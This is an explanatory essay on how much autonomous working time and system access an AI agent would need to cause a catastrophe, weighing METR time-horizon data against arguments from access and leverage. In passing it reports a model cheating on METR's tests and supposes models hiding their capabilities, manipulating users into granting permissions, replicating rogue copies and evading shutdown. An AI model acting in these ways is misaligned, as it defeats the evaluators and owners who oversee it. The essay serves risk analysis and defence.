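# How long an AI system must act on its own, and with how much access, to cause a catastrophe

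## Duration, access and damage: the terms of the question

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending payments. Companies now give agents work that would take a person hours, and some of those agents can change live systems such as customer databases and cloud servers. Researchers who study the risks disagree about how long an agent would have to act on its own before it could cause a catastrophe, and about how much the answer depends on what the agent already has access to. A catastrophe here means either a single event that causes an enormous number of deaths or enormous losses, or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

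Two examples without AI show how widely the time needed to cause damage can vary. Intruders spend eight months inside an electricity company's network, collecting passwords and avoiding detection, before they cut off any customers. A technician at the same company, logged in with administrator rights (permission to change anything on its computers), types one wrong command and erases every customer's billing records in under a minute.

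The intruders succeed only if they can sustain a plan for months and recover when parts of it fail, while the technician needs only the access rights that the company granted long before. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a dangerous agent would be more like the intruders or the technician. People often misunderstand each other because "how long" and "how much access" can each mean several things.

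### Agents, episodes and instances

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that can only read text and write more text. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, ordinary software that carries out the model's written requests and returns the results as text. For example, the model writes a request to list the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the command and returns the list, and the model reads it and writes its next request. Each pass through this loop is one step. A model with no tools can harm people only through what they read, but the same model can move money if it is connected to a payment system. Any claim about what an AI system could do therefore has to specify its tools.

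An episode is one continuous run of one agent, from its start until it finishes, somebody stops it or it uses up its budget. The budget is usually a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, runs its tests in episodes of this kind. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it starts six independent runs for each task, and in each one the agent works through many steps up to a token and time limit.

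An instance is one running copy of a model. Unlike a human expert, a model can work as many instances at once, which is already routine at the companies that build the models. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least sixteen. Cost limits how many instances can run. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, and the agents of the heaviest-using tenth used about $23,000 or more.

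Each instance has a context window, the text it can hold at once, which contains its instructions, its earlier output and the results from its tools. When the window fills up in a long episode, the scaffold must drop or condense older material, sometimes losing a detail that the agent needs later. A new instance starts with an empty window and has no information about earlier runs except what a person, a program or another instance gives it. Agents can work around this by writing notes to files that later episodes read. Joining short episodes through notes, hand-offs or many cooperating instances is called chaining. How well chaining works strongly affects how much danger can be inferred from the length of a single run.

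### Clock time, human time and steps

Someone who says that an agent "can work for ten hours" may have any of three quantities in mind.

Wall-clock time is the time that passes while the agent works. It is the measure that matters to a security team, because it determines how many chances people have to notice something and intervene. Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the same work, and researchers use it as a rough gauge of difficulty. The step count is the number of separate actions the agent takes.

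The number of steps an agent takes, the time it runs, and the time a person would need for the same task can differ widely. An agent copying a large archive between two servers might take one step and then wait nine hours, for a job that needs a minute of a technician's attention. An agent finding an obscure fault in a program might take eighty steps and forty minutes, where a person would need two days. We can infer almost nothing about the first agent's capabilities from its nine-hour run.

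The number of steps matters mainly because each one is a chance to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never repair a mistake would complete a hundred-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a thousand-step task almost never. Real agents notice and fix many of their errors, so this calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast, but it shows why long tasks are harder than short ones even when no single step is difficult. The technician's command is only one step, so even an agent that is right half the time has a 50% chance of getting it to work.

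Agents also typically work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete, METR estimates, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. An agent four times as fast as a person would get through sixteen hours of human work in four. A security team that planned its night shift around human working speed would therefore underestimate how much an agent could do in that time.

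Running time is harder to interpret when many instances work in parallel. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as one agent workday, and according to iXBT the company's agents now run for 5.7 such workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier. That is about 46 hours of work in a 24-hour day, spread across parallel instances, so it should not be read as a single 46-hour project. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which it treats as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A good deal of harmful work could be divisible, such as searching many computers for a weakness, and for that work total running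 time is the right measure.

### The time horizon and its latest value

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can manage. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the agent completes with 50% probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it similarly for software tasks. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human times (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*).

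METR's time horizon is, in its words, "a measure of the difficulty of a task". METR has had to clarify this because the name suggests a measure of how long an agent can act unsupervised. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in twenty minutes. The people in the comparison are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. The tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

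In August 2026, the newest entry in METR's running table of results was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May with a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two full working days. METR notes that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In January it had more than doubled its number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 out of 228 (METR 2026). But only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's online reference page *METR Benchmarking*, so there is little left to test an agent that does well on those five.

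In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the model's estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it leaves them out and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Progress on some capabilities is still exponential, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When asked to design new AI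 evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Sixteen hours is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the length of well-defined, checkable software tasks that the strongest models can complete half the time.

Measured task lengths are much shorter under stricter standards or on messier work. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment with nominees from more than thirty countries, estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers real work inside a leading laboratory, estimates that agents succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of cases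 when the job was to monitor a training run, but in 25% when it was to write the code that serves models to users.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats such company data as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In either case, an agent's time horizon does not measure what the agent was allowed to access.

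### Scope and leverage

An agent's scope is everything it can affect. Scope includes permissions, which are the operations a computer system allows the agent to perform, such as reading, changing or deleting files and creating user accounts. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys the agent uses to prove to other systems that it may act for a person or organisation, so one credential can bring a further set of permissions. Money widens scope because it buys computing power, services and human labour. Reach is the number of machines and people the agent can affect through whatever it controls.

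Suppose two agents built on the same model each have an hour's work to do on a company's sales records. One can only read a copy of the records. The other can change the live database and has credentials for the account that also holds the backups. The agents have the same time horizon, and a capability test would not distinguish them, but the first could at worst produce a wrong report, while the second might put the company out of business. Owners do not always know which kind of agent they have set up, because an agent's real scope includes any access that someone has left open, which may be much more than the owner intended.

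Leverage is the ratio of an action's effect to the effort and time it takes. Changing a setting that a million computers copy automatically may take the same keystrokes as correcting one customer's address, but it has far more leverage. The agent does not have to build the system that copies the setting, because other people already built it to avoid visiting a million computers. An agent with broad scope may still have low leverage, for example if it can open every record in a hospital but has to alter them one by one. An agent confined to a single file may have more leverage if all the other machines take their instructions from that file.

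### Preparation and execution

Harmful projects usually have a preparation phase, in which someone gains the access and tools, and an execution phase, in which someone does the damage. The intruders at the electricity company spent eight months on preparation and perhaps an evening on execution. In a sense, the technician's mistake also depended on months of preparation, but the company did that work when it hired him, trained him and gave him administrator rights.

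A figure for how long a catastrophe takes means little until it is clear who does the preparation. An agent that starts without access has to gain it, and the time this takes counts towards how long it must act unaided. An agent whose owner has already given it access can skip most of the preparation. Time horizons matter mainly for preparation, which is long and full of setbacks. For execution, wall-clock time is more useful because it determines whether anyone can step in before the damage is complete.

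### The positions

Some researchers hold that AI agents cannot cause a catastrophe until they can work coherently on their own for weeks or months, because they would need to gather resources, stay hidden and adapt as people fight back. Others reply that hours or even minutes are enough when an agent already has powerful access, acts through systems with global reach, or shares the work with many other instances. A middle view is that there is no single threshold, because the time required falls as access grows. An agent with an ordinary user's account might need months, while one that already controls a system millions of people depend on might need a few minutes.

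## The case that short task horizons keep AI from causing catastrophe

The view that AI agents would need weeks or months of unaided work to cause a catastrophe starts from an estimate of the labour required. A catastrophe here means an event that kills 100 million people, or anything worse. In 2025, the simplest version of this argument was a short calculation that covered only AI systems acting on their own, not people using AI to build weapons.

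Killing 100 million people would probably take many decades of skilled labour, perhaps centuries. A cautious estimate assumes only one work-year, or 2,000 hours, so an agent would need a time horizon of at least that long. The best models of 2025 had a horizon of about two hours, which would have to double about ten times to reach 2,000. Horizons were doubling roughly every six months, so dangerous agents looked about five years away.

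A breakthrough could shorten that, but closing the gap within six months would require a doubling every two and a half weeks. Judging by the computing power it saved, the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, equaled perhaps nine to fifteen months of ordinary progress, and two more years passed before large models such as GPT-2 appeared. Roughly five advances of that size would have to arrive within half a year. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits the argument less well, because it may have delivered five or more years of its field's progress at once. A similar leap in programming could automate AI research, which would speed up everything else. Even then, companies would need time to train the next models. They would also probably notice a tenfold gain before a thousandfold one, unless the models had learned to look weaker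 than they were.

### The same sum with 2026 figures

Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours brings the gap to a 2,000-hour horizon down to 125-fold, or about seven doublings. METR describes a long-run doubling time of seven months and a more recent one of about four, and in January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Counting from May 2026, when METR added the model to its table, a 2,000-hour horizon would arrive in January 2028 if doublings took 89 days and in September 2028 if they took four months. If growth fell back to the seven-month rate, it would arrive in mid-2030.

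The gap has therefore halved three times in about a year, an eightfold drop, while the original six-month pace would have halved it only twice. Some of the extra drop may come from changes in measurement, since METR enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime and had human timings for only five of the 31 longest, relying on estimates for the rest. The 16 hours is also a lower bound, so the true gap could already be smaller than 125-fold.

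All these horizons are for a 50% success rate. Judging by METR's figures, the horizon at 80% is probably about a quarter as long, so an agent that had to succeed four times in five would face a 500-fold gap. Closing it would take nine doublings, or three years at the four-month pace. The success rate an agent needs depends on what happens after a failure. An agent that could keep trying without anyone noticing could manage with a rate far below 50%. If people would shut it down after its first failed attempt, it might need a rate far above 50%.

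### METR's twenty-hour ceiling

METR reached a similar conclusion without estimating how much work a catastrophe takes. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, METR considered whether models OpenAI developed over the next six months could bring about either of two precursors to an AI takeover. One was AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise setting off a rapid "intelligence explosion". The other was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people and evade attempts to shut them down. METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low if models can do neither, though it allows that there may be other routes.

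The model's own horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 75 minutes to almost six hours. To project a worst case for April 2026, METR resampled its data many times to get a spread of plausible starting points and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models 60 days before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile, which only one projection in forty exceeds. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, a fivefold increase in five months. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating from the same data would give less than 20 hours, and it adopted 20 hours as its upper bound.

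Agents at that level would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks and more than half the time on longer ones, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it. METR also expected them to do worse outside its tests. Earlier agents could solve hard programming problems that take people an hour, but made what METR calls "catastrophic errors" when asked to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party.

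These weaknesses affect both precursors. People would still have to read and correct much of the agents' code, and METR estimates that in at least some areas this takes more than a tenth of the time it would have taken them to write it. Researchers who spend a tenth of their old working time on checking cannot become ten times faster, however quickly the agents write. A rogue agent would face police and fraud-prevention teams trying to find it and cut off its money, and METR expected that it would have to carry out much more complex operations, much more reliably, than METR's tests require.

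METR judged a 20-hour horizon too low for danger but did not say where danger would begin, so someone could accept that judgment and still think 100 hours would be enough. The 2,000-hour argument, by contrast, claims to give a minimum. METR's conclusion also assumed no major breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power, and it relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. The assessment excluded misuse by people and mostly excluded sabotage by agents inside AI companies, which METR regarded as a possible route to takeover that needs neither precursor.

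The projection covered only OpenAI's models. METR added one of them, GPT-5.4, to its table on 10 April 2026. Smith, in an AI-generated news item on gentic.news, gives its horizon as about 5.7 hours under METR's usual scoring. If that figure is right, the horizon was less than half the worst case. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the projection did not cover, passed 13 hours 25 minutes within weeks of the April date and may have passed 20 hours.

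The time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that cheated on some of METR's tests in June, are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below the 20-hour ceiling. METR (2026) reports a standard estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating runs, the interval is 13 to 11,400 hours. METR's tasks cannot show whether a model has passed 20 hours, because their measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

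METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It still thought that limits on models' capabilities did more to prevent catastrophic loss of control than their alignment (whether their aims match their developers'), though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

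### A checkpoint at two to eight hours

AI developers have also used task length in their safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two thresholds for AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Both are hard to test for directly, so Anthropic added an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic considered a model that could not do this to be safely below both thresholds.

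If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. It would also publish an update and begin testing for the full thresholds. The policy describes the checkpoint as relevant to other abilities too, such as a model copying itself without help. Under the company's first policy, from 2023, early signs of self-replication were enough to require ASL-3 protections, and tasks of two to eight hours were used to measure those signs. A later version made those tasks only a checkpoint.

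Anthropic's rule supports using task length as an early warning. Its upper end, eight hours, is only 0.4% of a work-year, and Anthropic did not claim that a model would be dangerous on reaching it. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least twice that long, although succeeding at half of METR's tasks is not quite the same as handling "a wide range" of such work. Anthropic has since reorganised the policy around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

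### Why staying on course for months might be the hard part

The argument that an AI would have to act on its own for a long time to cause a catastrophe depends on more than the total hours of work. A project that lasts months may be harder than short jobs totaling the same number of hours, because mistakes accumulate, opponents react and the original plan stops fitting the situation.

If an agent has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a human 16 hours, and it fails at a constant rate, it would have a 25% chance of finishing a 32-hour task and about a 6% chance of finishing a 64-hour one. Finishing a 2,000-hour project would be as unlikely as winning 125 coin tosses in a row. To have an even chance of finishing it, the agent would need to fail 125 times less often per hour of human work.

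Real failures are less random than that. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed probably required something the model could not do. A long project is more likely than a short one to include such a step, and the same model would not get past it by trying again. But a project without one could go much better than the coin tosses suggest.

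In a software test, the problem stays the same while the agent works on it. A rogue agent that pays for its servers with stolen money might have its bank account frozen and need another source of money before the next bill came due. Each week of activity would also leave more records for investigators to connect. The agent would have to work out what its opponents knew and what they would do next, which a typical programming task doesn't require.

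METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents could finish projects worth days or weeks of human work when the results were easy to check, but were worse at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. This is some of the best evidence that short task horizons keep AI from causing catastrophe, because it suggests that a horizon measured on software tasks overstates how long an agent could carry out a plan that people were trying to stop.

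The weakness may not last. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A months-long project needs both, and both have been improving along with the time horizon.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a reason why long-term strategy might stay difficult even for very capable systems. They separate short-term goals, whose results people can judge on their own merits, from long-term ones. Designing a bridge is short-term in this sense, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Taking over the world would be long-term, since it might involve setting up companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building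 laboratories in secret.

Proponents of this case argue that the advantage of greater intelligence shrinks as plans get longer. In weather forecasting, elaborate models do much better than simple rules for the coming days, but their lead disappears further ahead because small uncertainties grow. Society is at least as hard to predict, because people react to one another.

Some proponents of this case cite Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership. Chief executives of companies with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned around three times as much. If quick processing were the key, these proponents would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers. The data cover only the range of human ability, though, so they are a weak guide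 to how a system far outside that range would perform.

Barak and Edelman's other reason is that long tasks are harder to train on. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results. If the reward comes only after the last step and any step can lead to a dead end, the chance of learning anything useful falls exponentially with the number of steps. They therefore expected the most useful AI systems to be those trained on short tasks. The growth in task horizons since 2022 suggests that this obstacle was less severe than it looked, at least for software tasks that a program can score.

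Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone may build a powerful AI that can plan over years. They argue that it would have no decisive advantage over people who had short-term AI systems to help them, for instance by making important computer systems much harder to break into. This argument addresses the fear of lasting disempowerment, and it assumes a contest long enough for the defenders' tools to matter. It has much less force against an attack that kills millions of people within a few days. An AI system also would not need to be the better strategist overall, since one successful plan that people failed to foresee could be enough.

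### What the argument needs

The most serious objection to the 2,000-hour calculation is that it compares two different quantities. The 2,000 hours are the total labour in a project, while METR's time horizon applies to single tasks that are hard to split up, such as its example of debugging a complex system. If a catastrophe consisted of many small, separate jobs, an agent would not need a long horizon, however many hours the jobs took in total.

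The argument survives this objection only if some part of the project takes about 2,000 hours and cannot be divided, which would make the project's irreducible horizon about a year. This is easier to satisfy because the original estimate was cautious. If the whole project took 100,000 hours, or fifty years of labour, the indivisible part would be only 2% of it. The most likely candidate is overall direction, which includes keeping the operation secret, remembering why the agent abandoned earlier plans, and knowing how the pieces fit together. Someone has to do this for as long as the project lasts, and a helper who has seen only one piece cannot easily take over.

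The one-year figure for unbroken understanding is a guess, and when the gap closes depends heavily on it. The table shows how long the gap would take to close from the 16-hour horizon of May 2026, for different lengths of the longest indivisible part.

| Longest indivisible part | Gap from 16 hours | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 89 days each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 125-fold | 7.0 | 28 months | 20 months | 49 months |
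| Three months (500 hours) | 31-fold | 5.0 | 20 months | 15 months | 35 months |
| One month (167 hours) | 10-fold | 3.4 | 14 months | 10 months | 24 months |
| One week (40 hours) | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 5 months | 4 months | 9 months |

If the longest part that can't be split up takes a month instead of a year, the wait is half as long. If it takes only a week, agents would already have closed the gap by October 2026 at the four-month pace, and current models' short horizons would no longer offer protection. People who find the 2,000-hour sum reassuring are therefore relying mostly on their sense of how far a catastrophic project can be broken up, which nobody has measured.

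The argument also has to rule out hand-offs. If notes from one episode were good enough to continue the work in the next, a task that seems to need a single continuous effort could become a series of shorter ones. A person who joins a long project halfway through does something similar, usually losing some time and repeating a few mistakes. The 2,000-hour view holds up if the losses at each hand-off are so large, or so hard to repair, that a chain of short episodes fails before the project is finished.

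Finally, the agent has to do the work itself. The 2,000 hours include finding a way into well-defended systems, raising money and building any tools the plan requires. An agent that already has powerful access can skip much of this preparation.

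## The case that hours of action are enough with the right access

People who reject the 2,000-hour argument often accept that a catastrophe would take an enormous amount of work. They reply that an agent could begin when most of that work is done, act for an hour, and need only the skill that the last hour demands. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Other people can do the preparation, or an owner can hand its results to the agent as permissions.
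2. From some positions, one action affects millions of machines or people at once.
3. The harm from such an action can be complete before anyone responds.
4. The length of the harmful episode therefore sets no ceiling on the damage.

Criminals can already buy access instead of preparing it themselves. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes four networks of hijacked devices, such as webcams and routers, that together had infected more than 3 million machines. The operators sold access to others. An owner who gives an AI agent an administrator's account for routine maintenance spares it similar preparation, though legally and with no harm in mind.

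Preparation can also last far longer than the attack. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* reports that Russian intruders spent a year and a half inside Ukraine's electricity grid and that the strike took thirty minutes. An agent that took over only for the strike would have needed half an hour of coherent work and the intruders' knowledge of the grid.

A system can have this kind of reach in a position that nobody considers powerful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on normal accident theory, the idea that small failures can combine into very large ones when a system is complex and its parts depend tightly on one another. Its example of speed is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main American share indices fell and rebounded within half an hour. The fall briefly erased almost $1 trillion,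 and investigators traced it to one large sell order and the automated selling that followed. The collapse took minutes, but it depended on a move to automated trading that had taken years and that nobody intended as preparation for a crash.

The claim that harm can be complete before anyone responds is harder to establish when the harm is 100 million deaths. Someone could cut off a region's power or water in minutes, but most of the deaths would come over the following weeks. Such an action would therefore be enough only if engineers could not restore the supply quickly.

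All three premises also have to hold for the same position. The third premise is false for an agent that controls a system used by millions if the operators can reverse any change within minutes. The evidence relevant to each premise is different.

| Premise | Evidence that tests it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Others can supply the preparation | The permissions, credentials and money that owners give agents; how long past attackers needed to prepare | Owners keep agents' access narrow, and stolen access is hard to pass on |
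| One action can reach millions | Malware and faulty updates that spread worldwide; market reactions to a single message or program | Actions with the widest reach do little damage to each person |
| Harm can be complete before a response | Destructive actions by coding agents; the speed of security teams, regulators and automatic safeguards | People usually stop or undo the damage in time |

### How much of the work has to be continuous

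An agent that has to do its own preparation may still not need a year-long horizon, because a project's total labour is a poor guide to how hard the work is to sustain. At 500 words an hour, a person would need 2 million hours, or 1,000 work-years, to write a billion words of fiction. A language model can produce the same quantity as 200,000 separate short stories, each of which would take a person about ten hours. That doesn't show that the model could run a thousand-year project. Similarly, *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

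In a related correction in January 2026, METR described the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI system can replace, meaning work whose steps must happen one after another. The relevant measure for a catastrophe is therefore the project's irreducible horizon, the serial labour that cannot be split into separate tasks.

One way to make this precise is to imagine a relay of skilled people who each work on the project for a fixed number of hours and then leave for good. The irreducible horizon is the smallest number of hours per person at which the relay can still finish the project. The relay's total hours also need a limit, since an unlimited supply of people could sometimes succeed by brute force. Ten hours each is plenty for the billion words of fiction, but writers working on one long novel with a consistent plot might each need weeks just to absorb what the others had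 written.

People very rarely do months of software work without outside feedback, and much of the work happens in teams, according to *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*. This suggests very long undivided tasks hardly exist, and it is hard to name one that would take a full year. It also shows how much human projects rely on colleagues and customers to catch mistakes, and an agent working in secret would have to do without most of that help.

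In 2025 a critic of the 2,000-hour calculation argued that once AI systems can reliably handle month-long tasks, task length might limit them no more than it limits people. The critic thought it unlikely, but possible, that this would already be true at one week. METR's headline figures don't show that level of reliability, because they are for tasks that an agent completes only half the time.

The 2025 forecast *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projected that agents would manage one work-month of software engineering, or 167 hours, by the end of 2027 if the recent pace continued and by the end of 2029 at the slower historical pace. But a work-month here is roughly what a new employee achieves in a first project. Someone who has worked with a system for years can do much more in a month, and a person planning to damage it might need that familiarity.

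The critic's example of a catastrophe that requires no very long subtask was a coordinated wave of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure around the world, which could plausibly kill 100 million people. Four obstacles kept AI systems from doing this by themselves in 2025. The models lacked programming skill, could not follow even a passable plan without blundering, and would have struggled to find enough unmonitored computing power. The fourth obstacle was alignment, since a model whose aims matched its developers' would not attempt the attacks. Only the trouble with following a plan depended much on task length, and the critic would not have been very surprised if a model that overcame it still failed at many day-long AI research tasks.

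Lack of skill has since become less of an obstacle. Claude Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert hacking tasks in simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a large coordinated attack on the United States as plausible partly for that reason. The tasks were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weakened system to find a hidden piece of text. Success at them is evidence of technical skill, but only weak evidence that a system could find money and computing power or keep an operation secret.

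The critic agreed with the calculation's conclusion, putting the chance of a large-scale AI catastrophe within six months at below 5%, and objected only to the reasoning.

Splitting a project into smaller pieces helps only if the agent can do every piece. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* notes that people usually do better on a hard task when they get more time, while AI systems' scores level off once a task is beyond their horizon. When Claude played the video game *Pokémon*, it spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, forgetting where it was and repeating itself. If a model got stuck like that on even one indivisible part of a catastrophic project, neither more hours nor more copies with the same weakness would get it through. Splitting the project therefore shortens the horizon an agent needs, perhaps to a month or a week, but the agent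 must still be able to complete the longest piece.

### Catastrophe without an AI that plans

In one familiar account of catastrophic AI, a single system must make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would involve, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. Task length matters a great deal on that account, because a system pursuing its own aims against human opposition would have to keep planning for as long as the conflict lasted.

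The three abilities could instead be divided between an AI system and the people using it. A state intelligence agency might have a model that is excellent at breaking into networks and writing persuasive messages but sets no goals of its own. Officials would choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and work out how to answer each countermeasure. The model would work in short bursts, and the officials would carry the plan forward from one burst to the next. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims or strategy of its own, and people spent years planning the attack.

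The combined group still has to plan, but a model's time horizon doesn't measure planning that a person does. If an official can keep a five-year plan in mind, the plan may require only a model that can stay coherent for two hours.

Human direction limits an attack because an official can supervise only so many agents at once, whereas an autonomous system has no such bottleneck. The instructions passing between people and agents also leave a trail that investigators can follow, and the people involved can quarrel, defect or go to prison. We should therefore expect a human-directed attack to be smaller or easier to detect than one by a fully autonomous system of equal ability, but these drawbacks don't imply that it would come later, since it requires less of the model.

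The 2,000-hour calculation excluded misuse by people, so this argument doesn't contradict it. Together, they imply that a short horizon gives some protection against AI systems acting alone, but much less against people who misuse them.

A catastrophe might happen without anyone planning it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish malfunctions caused by misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which have other causes. They argue that solving alignment would not rule out pure malfunctions. An agent that misreads an instruction while it controls something important could do great harm within one episode, without a hidden goal or long-term strategy. However, most of the wrong commands an agent could send to a power grid by mistake would cause a fault that engineers know how to fix, whereas an attacker would look for the few that would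 not.

### How the time required falls as access grows

The 2,000-hour argument and the argument from access may describe two ends of one scale, from agents that must first gain access to agents that already have it. Stix and colleagues' definition of a "state of vulnerability" covers both. Society is in that state when advanced AI systems have acquired, or could acquire on their own, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

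The work an agent must do unaided is the remaining preparation plus the execution. Access reduces the preparation but leaves the execution roughly unchanged. For example, three agents built on the same model, each with a 16-hour horizon, might work in a company whose software thousands of other companies depend on. To cause the worst harm possible there, an agent must control the system that distributes the software.

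The agent with no access has to find money and computers to run on, get into the company and then gain control of the distribution system, without anyone noticing. The agent with an ordinary employee's account can read internal documents and send messages that colleagues trust, but it has to get past the safeguards that keep most employees out of the system. The agent with the system administrator's account already controls the system, so it only has to choose a harmful action and carry it out.

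Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled person starting with no access would need 200 hours to get into an employee's account, another 100 to gain administrator access, and four to do the damage. Suppose also that agents work four times as fast as people and fail at a constant rate for each hour the work would take a person.

| Starting access | Human work still to do | Running time | Chance of finishing in one attempt |
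|---|---|---|---|
| None | 304 hours | 76 hours | About 1 in 500,000 |
| Ordinary employee | 104 hours | 26 hours | About 1% |
| System administrator | 4 hours | 1 hour | About 84% |

If the model's horizon doubled to 32 hours, the outsider's chance would rise more than 700-fold, to about 1 in 700, while the employee-level agent's would rise to about 10% and the administrator's from 84% to 92%. Better models therefore increase the danger from outsiders far more, proportionally, than the danger from administrators. Capability tests are most informative about agents that start with no access, so a company that relies on them alone could overlook the danger from an agent it has already put in charge of a vital system.

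Running many instances helps most in the middle of the scale. With 100 independent attempts, the employee-level agent would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success, while the outsider's chance would be only about 1 in 5,000. Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same points. Each failure might also alert the defenders, who in this example have about a day to stop the employee-level agent but only an hour to stop the administrator.

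The time an agent needs could fall sharply without any improvement in the model if its access suddenly widens. A password left in a shared document could move an agent from the first row of the table to the last, and so could a manager who grants broad permissions because they are tired of approving requests. Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions, in which case gaining access might take one conversation instead of weeks. They also expect economic and strategic pressure to lead organisations to give AI systems wider access in more critical settings.

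Stix and colleagues therefore advise owners to give a system only the permissions its task requires, partly because developers know more about what they let a system do than about what it is capable of or inclined to do. They also advise owners to consider, before connecting a system to a tool or resource, every action the connection would make possible and how a failure could spread to other systems. These measures keep agents in the upper rows of the table, where a short horizon still offers protection.

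### Guarded positions and recoverable shocks

Critics of the access argument can point out that few kinds of access would let an AI system cause a catastrophe within hours, and that owners guard them. A company that sends software to millions of computers has strong reasons to limit who can change it, check changes before release and watch for intruders. If getting past those defences takes most of the effort, the argument depends on owners giving the system access or attackers selling it.

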